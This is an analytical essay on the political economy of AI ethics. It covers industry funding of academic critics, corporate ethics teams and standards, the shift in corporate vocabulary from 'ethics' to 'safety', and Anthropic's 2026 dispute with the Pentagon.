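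Corinne Cath and Os Keyes wrote about their doctoral years in a chapter of the anthology. Cath began her doctorate in 2016 and joined projects for large social media companies on subjects such as the ethics of using AI to moderate content. When she suggested discussing the companies' business model, which depends on collecting data about users, the objections often came from senior academics. They told her that the money came without conditions and that they could say what they wanted, but that they would not tell a company to give up its "golden goose". She concludes that companies choose academics whose criticism they can tolerate, and so rarely need to forbid anything.

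Keyes had a different experience. In 2019 they won a Microsoft fellowship that paid three years of tuition and salary and left them free to choose their research. They then testified to Washington state's legislature in favour of regulating facial recognition, and Microsoft took the other side. It argued that it could deal with the technology's biases itself with help from diverse experts, people much like Keyes. Keyes was also spending more time with Microsoft's researchers and less with the communities whose problems had led them to the subject.

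Cath and Keyes offer the most direct evidence of a narrowed agenda, because Cath describes proposing a specific topic that her seniors turned down. But she doesn't name the companies or the academics, and both authors describe their stories as composites. Keyes kept the fellowship while publicly opposing a Microsoft product. Keyes thinks Microsoft gained because it could present the solution as in-house. It may have, but the simpler lesson is that a company can pay a critic without controlling what the critic says.

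### Remedies

Cath and Keyes question who is in a position to solve the problem by refusing company money. A senior professor can turn down a grant more easily than a doctoral student, and can also better withstand criticism for accepting one. Researchers can take the money and ignore the sponsor only until companies start telling each other about it. Cath and Keyes prefer what the political theorist Bonnie Honig calls feminist refusal, which treats both accepting and declining as tactics. Researchers choose between them with colleagues and keep the decision under review. They might, for example, join an industry project and study the limits on what the company will change. Cath could then have reported the missing business model as a finding.

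Young and colleagues want FAccT to follow medicine and collect fuller information about researchers' interests. Some researchers do not volunteer this information. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises an article on AI policy that did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors, one of whom was a vice-president at Meta. Disclosure helps readers to discount what they read, but the Pymetrics paper's scope was still restricted even though it named its funder and the funder's employees. Limits on sponsorship have a similar weakness, since five technology companies could provide all of FAccT's sponsorship, a fifth each, and still satisfy the proposed cap.

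The critics and activists whom the anthology's editors interviewed, including Meredith Whittaker and Alex Hanna, put more hope in researchers organising as university workers. This would address job insecurity, since researchers can more easily decline a grant, or publish something a sponsor dislikes, when colleagues will defend their jobs. Because organising would not replace the grant money, Cath and Keyes also ask governments to fund critical research, particularly on questions that companies avoid.

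Members of Day's reading group doubted that untainted money exists, and charitable foundations are the most awkward case. Barocas and Hildebrandt point out that many foundations depend on fortunes from the technology industry, that the donors may still vote on their boards, and that the foundations often invest in the companies a conference hopes to avoid. A conference that turns to foundations may also divert money from advocacy groups that have no other source of funding. On this view, corporate sponsorship is a rough tax on the companies that cause the problems, though the reviewers would prefer a real tax distributed by independent public bodies.

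Ochigame's essay suggests that tainted money does not always prevent criticism. It first appeared in *The Intercept*, which Omidyar funded, and it attacked work at MIT that Omidyar had also helped to pay for. Ochigame mentioned the connection in a footnote and took no fee. Omidyar had much less to lose from the essay than a company selling the technologies it criticised. It may therefore be more useful to ask how much a funder stands to lose from the research, and whether it can withdraw the money if it dislikes the findings. By that standard, an eBay fortune is a safer source of money than Amazon for research on facial recognition, though perhaps not for research on online marketplaces.

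## What technology companies gain, and whether their conduct changes

Researchers get grants and salaried posts from this trade, but the companies' return is harder to identify. Phan and her colleagues think it is mostly reputation, while Steinhoff thinks Big Tech also gets research it can use.

If companies are spending money on AI ethics to improve their reputations, it is not clear that the spending has worked. Tech Policy Press' *Silicon Valley’s Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play* cites a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, in which only 44 per cent of respondents worldwide expected businesses to use AI in ways they approved of. Trust might have been lower without a decade of principles and ethics boards, and a company may only need to impress a few legislators and large customers. Even so, the survey result is a reason to look for other benefits to companies.

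### Research that companies can use

Steinhoff takes his theory from the economist Cecilia Rikap, who studies "intellectual monopolies", large companies whose power comes from controlling knowledge. Such a company works with universities and smaller firms that it doesn't own, sets the direction of their research, and ends up owning most of what can be sold. Rikap calls this arrangement a "subordinated innovation network". By 2019 Google had published 6,447 papers, with co-authors from 3,397 other organisations, but it shared ownership of only 65 of its 25,538 patents and patent applications.

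Those figures cover all of Google's research, so they are weak evidence about ethics in particular. Steinhoff's closer comparison is with open-source software. Anyone may use it, but a company with huge data centres can use it more profitably than most. Much the same is true of a published method for detecting bias.

In Steinhoff's account, people who make a living from AI ethics can conclude that ethics and profit are irreconcilable, which makes their own research pointless and puts off industry funders. Or they can assume that the two are compatible and look for improvements a company could accept, so nobody at Google has to tell them what to do. Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of what she calls surveillance capitalism, describes a cycle in which a company begins collecting a new kind of data and waits for people to get used to it. If they object, the company makes limited changes and then carries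 on in a form to which the objections no longer apply. Steinhoff thinks AI ethics is useful in this cycle because it supplies the limited changes.

Steinhoff tests this on four attempts to turn principles into working methods:

- In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because people might misuse it. Its competitors did not adopt the practice, and after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 they rushed out models of their own.
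- Microsoft set up a committee called Aether, through which employees could raise ethical concerns with management. In early 2023 it laid off its Ethics and Society team, which had reportedly been responsible for getting the principles into products. A vice-president had told the team that the priority was to move OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed".
- The consultant Cansu Canca separates core values, such as autonomy, from instrumental ones, such as privacy, and advises companies to call in an ethics expert when core values clash. Her method doesn't consider a clash between a value and profit.
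- Jessica Morley and colleagues propose "ethics as a service", which divides responsibility between a company's staff and an outside board. Digital Catapult, which sells this approach, funded the research. Morley and her colleagues admit that the extra cost may conflict with short-term commercial incentives.

The first two cases are good evidence that companies drop ethical work when it gets in the way. But all four are poor evidence for the theory, because none shows a Big Tech company making money from something ethicists invented. Digital Catapult sells an ethicists' method, but it is a consultancy, not a Big Tech company. If Microsoft had been getting valuable innovations from its ethics team, it would have had less reason to lay the team off. Steinhoff acknowledges that his argument is theoretical and needs empirical research.

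"Gender Shades", a study of face-analysis programs, would have been a better example for him. Microsoft and IBM improved their programs after this audit, which they hadn't commissioned, so they did gain usable research. But the example weakens the other half of his claim, that such innovations don't make AI more ethical. Making fewer mistakes with darker-skinned women is an ethical improvement, unless one thinks more accurate facial recognition is worse because the police will use it more.

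### Whether profit and ethics have to conflict

Steinhoff's theory rests on the premise that capital and ethics can't be reconciled. One of his two arguments for this is that the definition of capital doesn't include ethics. That shows only that capital doesn't require ethical conduct, so a choice can still be both profitable and ethical, as fixing the biased recruitment program may be.

His other argument is that competition punishes any company that spends money on anything except increasing its value. This argument is stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory, because intellectual monopolies are the companies least constrained by competition and so should be the most able to spend money on ethics. Steinhoff could answer that even a monopolist has shareholders, and that the rush to release chatbots showed how quickly competition can return. He mentions that Alphabet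 lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in its first public demonstration. That suggests investors wanted Google to catch up, but also that they can punish a company for releasing a product too early.

The argument from competition also applies mainly to restraint a company adopts alone. When a law binds every company in a market, obeying it doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage against domestic rivals. Marx wrote at length about the laws that shortened the English working day, and English capitalism survived them. So even if Steinhoff is right about competition, it doesn't follow that ethics and capitalism are incompatible. A more modest conclusion is that expensive ethical commitments are unlikely to last unless a law requires them.

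### Evidence from inside companies

The employees responsible for ethics are best placed to say whether it changes anything. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at technology companies, most of whom had ethics as part of their job. They call such employees "ethics owners" because, in corporate jargon, the owner of a project is responsible for making sure it gets done across the organisation.

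The interviews predate ChatGPT and are best read as history, but they show the obstacles ethics owners faced. Metcalf and colleagues found that three beliefs shaped the job. Companies trusted talented engineers to judge ethical questions themselves, looked for technical solutions to social problems, and treated the market as the limit of what was possible. One interviewee said that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". On this view ethics is a kind of insurance, and a company can benefit from it without fooling the public or stealing an innovation. It also gives the company a reason to change its conduct, but only where it expects trouble.

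Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, examined what happens to ethical advice by interviewing 25 people, mainly current and former members of responsible AI teams. Most product teams were friendly, but the ethics workers usually couldn't delay a launch or demand money for better data. Engineers asked what score a model had to reach to count as fair, but often there was no clear answer. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the ethics workers relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

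Some of them succeeded anyway. A researcher called Kate (a pseudonym) very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Others did well when a team consulted them before training its model. Ali and colleagues conclude that companies do act on ethical advice, but inconsistently, depending on who gives it and who receives it. They cite Phan and her colleagues among the critics who see ethics as subordinate to corporate interests, and they consider ethics-washing alone too simple an explanation.

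One of the four authors worked at Google, and many of the more than 150 people they contacted declined to take part, often because of non-disclosure agreements. It is hard to know which way this biases the findings, because those who declined may include people with worse stories as well as people who stopped a bad product and can't talk about it. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that companies rarely discuss products they chose not to launch. But Steinhoff cites a survey of 211 software companies in which AI ethics guidelines had no notable effect on practice. The two findings are compatible, since guidelines can have no effect on their own and still help a persuasive employee who quotes them at the right meeting.

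Employees are also an audience for corporate ethics. Kim (2025), in *The Internal Effects of Corporate “Tech Ethics”*, analysed interviews with 32 professionals at American Big Tech companies. Those who trusted their employer's ethics programme tended to think that the company had dealt adequately with its scandals, and they defended their own work as ethical. Those who distrusted it reported more unease and disillusionment. Companies that compete for engineers would presumably value the favourable views highly. But the interviews can't show that the programmes produced those views, because people who already think well of their employer are more likely to believe what it says about ethics.

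*Reflexivity Under Algorithmic Capitalism*, a 2026 conference paper based on 65 interviews with professionals at Google, traces ethical reflection to team dynamics and company routines as well as individual deliberation. If so, a company would improve its conduct more by changing who can stop a launch than by hiring more conscientious people.

### Toolkits, consultants and certificates

An engineer who asks for a passing score wants ethics as a tool, and a market now supplies such tools. Fairness toolkits are software packages that compare how well a model performs for different groups of people. They can reveal a real problem, such as a recruitment program that rejects qualified women. Metcalf and colleagues worry that toolkits and checklists also give the impression that ethics "has been done" once someone has used them.

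Consultancies sell advice in a similar form. In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) describe the "universal principles" that Accenture adapted from the ethics of medical research. These principles put most of the responsibility on individual data scientists. They point out that data scientists can follow such a code faithfully while their employer uses the results to violate people's rights. In the Facebook scandal, Cambridge Analytica and its partner, Global Science Research, each claimed to have handled its own part properly.

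International standards are the most formal version of AI ethics as a product. Hristova and Magee trace one of them, ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that grew out of an earlier one from Australia and New Zealand. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. A related guide introduces "risk appetite", or how much risk an organisation is willing to take on. Hristova and Magee also examined a draft standard for AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, which copies the structure of ISO 31000 clause by clause. Because Australia has little AI technology to export, its standards body has cited ISO 31000 as a model for gaining influence over AI.

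Hristova and Magee argue that this vocabulary turns an ethical question into a calculation of how much danger to accept in return for value. The maker of the recruitment program would ask how much risk of discrimination it can tolerate, though the applicants who bear that risk might have chosen a different level. The criticism is fair, but nobody can deploy a useful technology without accepting some risk. If a company writes down its limit, outsiders can at least see what it decided and whom to blame.

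ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 only give guidance. Companies that want a certificate can use ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system. An auditor checks that the company has policies, people responsible for them, and a process for assessing and reviewing risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate. Certification comes close to the commodity that Phan and her colleagues describe, because a company can pay for the audit and show the result to customers. An independent audit is harder to fake than a page of principles, but it covers how a company manages AI, not whether any particular model is fair or safe.

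### Whether ethics delays law

Critics of ethics washing have long said that companies promote ethics to avoid legislation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list this tactic among 27 ways companies influence or evade regulation. Their definition of ethics washing also covers empty claims about transparency and safety. The list also includes lobbying, hiring former officials and disregarding existing laws.

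Birhane and colleagues looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the rest came from the researchers' own collection. Two people read each article, and they often disagreed at first about what counted. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The researchers state that their results don't show any effect on regulation, so the study can't establish that ethics delayed a law.

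Their results even suggest that ethics may have become less important as an argument against regulation. The most common arguments in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Calls for self-regulation were less common. A company has less need to point to its ethics board if it can openly tell a government that rules will hurt growth.

The European case also fits the delay theory badly. Metzinger says industry representatives had the "red lines" removed from the expert group's guidelines in 2019, but the AI Act of 2024 banned some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring. Lobbying may have weakened the Act elsewhere. Companies also don't always want delay. Hristova and Magee note that Mark Zuckerberg has endorsed more government oversight of Facebook, and that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones.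 They cite research that found Google and Facebook gained market share after the EU's data protection law came into force.

### From "ethics" to "safety"

Companies may also have shifted from talking about ethics to talking about safety and risk. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) searched 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most mentions announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. In 2024, OpenAI's articles mentioned ethics 7 times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times.

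OpenAI's research publications used the vocabulary more often, in 31 of 180 cases. Two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside the company, which suggests that OpenAI adjusts its language to its collaborators.

Wilfley and colleagues say that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, and they regard the result as ethics washing. Their table gives little support to the idea that safety replaced ethics, because it records no mentions of ethics before 2019 and never more than seven in a year. The yearly totals are also raw counts, so they rise when OpenAI publishes more. Even a large change in a word's frequency can mislead. "Policy", for example, was common in 2017 and 2018 mostly because it is a technical term for the rule a program uses to choose its actions.

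Word counts at one company can't show why it chose the words. OpenAI may prefer "safety" because it sounds less political, or because its staff are trying to prevent accidents and misuse. It would be more useful to ask whether companies now pay for safety research, posts and endorsements that improve their standing, as they did with ethics. If they do, Phan and her colleagues' argument, including its weaknesses, would apply to safety with little change.

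### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense is a harder test of the argument. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

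In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

Phan and her colleagues published their argument years before this happened, so applying it here is a new test. On the obvious reading, the case counts against them. They hold that ethics keeps its value only while its effects stay limited, but Anthropic kept its restrictions even though doing so damaged its relations with a very large customer and earned it a label that could put off others. A company that wanted only to appear virtuous could have dropped the restrictions and published another set of principles.

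On the other reading, the refusal also helped Anthropic's reputation. The company presents itself as unusually careful, and people are more likely to believe this when acting on it requires a sacrifice. Some customers and job applicants may have come to trust Anthropic because of the dispute. This doesn't make the commitment insincere, since a sacrifice that shows a company means what it says also improves its reputation. It would help to know how much business Anthropic lost and gained, and whether it would have held out if the negotiations had stayed secret.

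Anthropic's limits ruled out two uses and left room for other military work, and the limit on surveillance protected only Americans. A defender of the thesis could add that these limits were narrow, but if a refusal on this scale counts as a limited effect, it is hard to imagine what wouldn't. A better defense of the thesis is that if the Pentagon can buy a similar model without the restrictions, Anthropic's refusal changes its own conduct much more than the military's. Only a law that bound every supplier, or the Pentagon itself, would prevent such a purchase.

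The case also involves pressure from the state, which the economy-of-virtue argument mostly leaves out. Phan and her colleagues expect the market to penalise ethics that goes too far, but here the government imposed the penalty. The majority on the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A supplier needs some control of that kind to enforce limits on how a customer uses its product.
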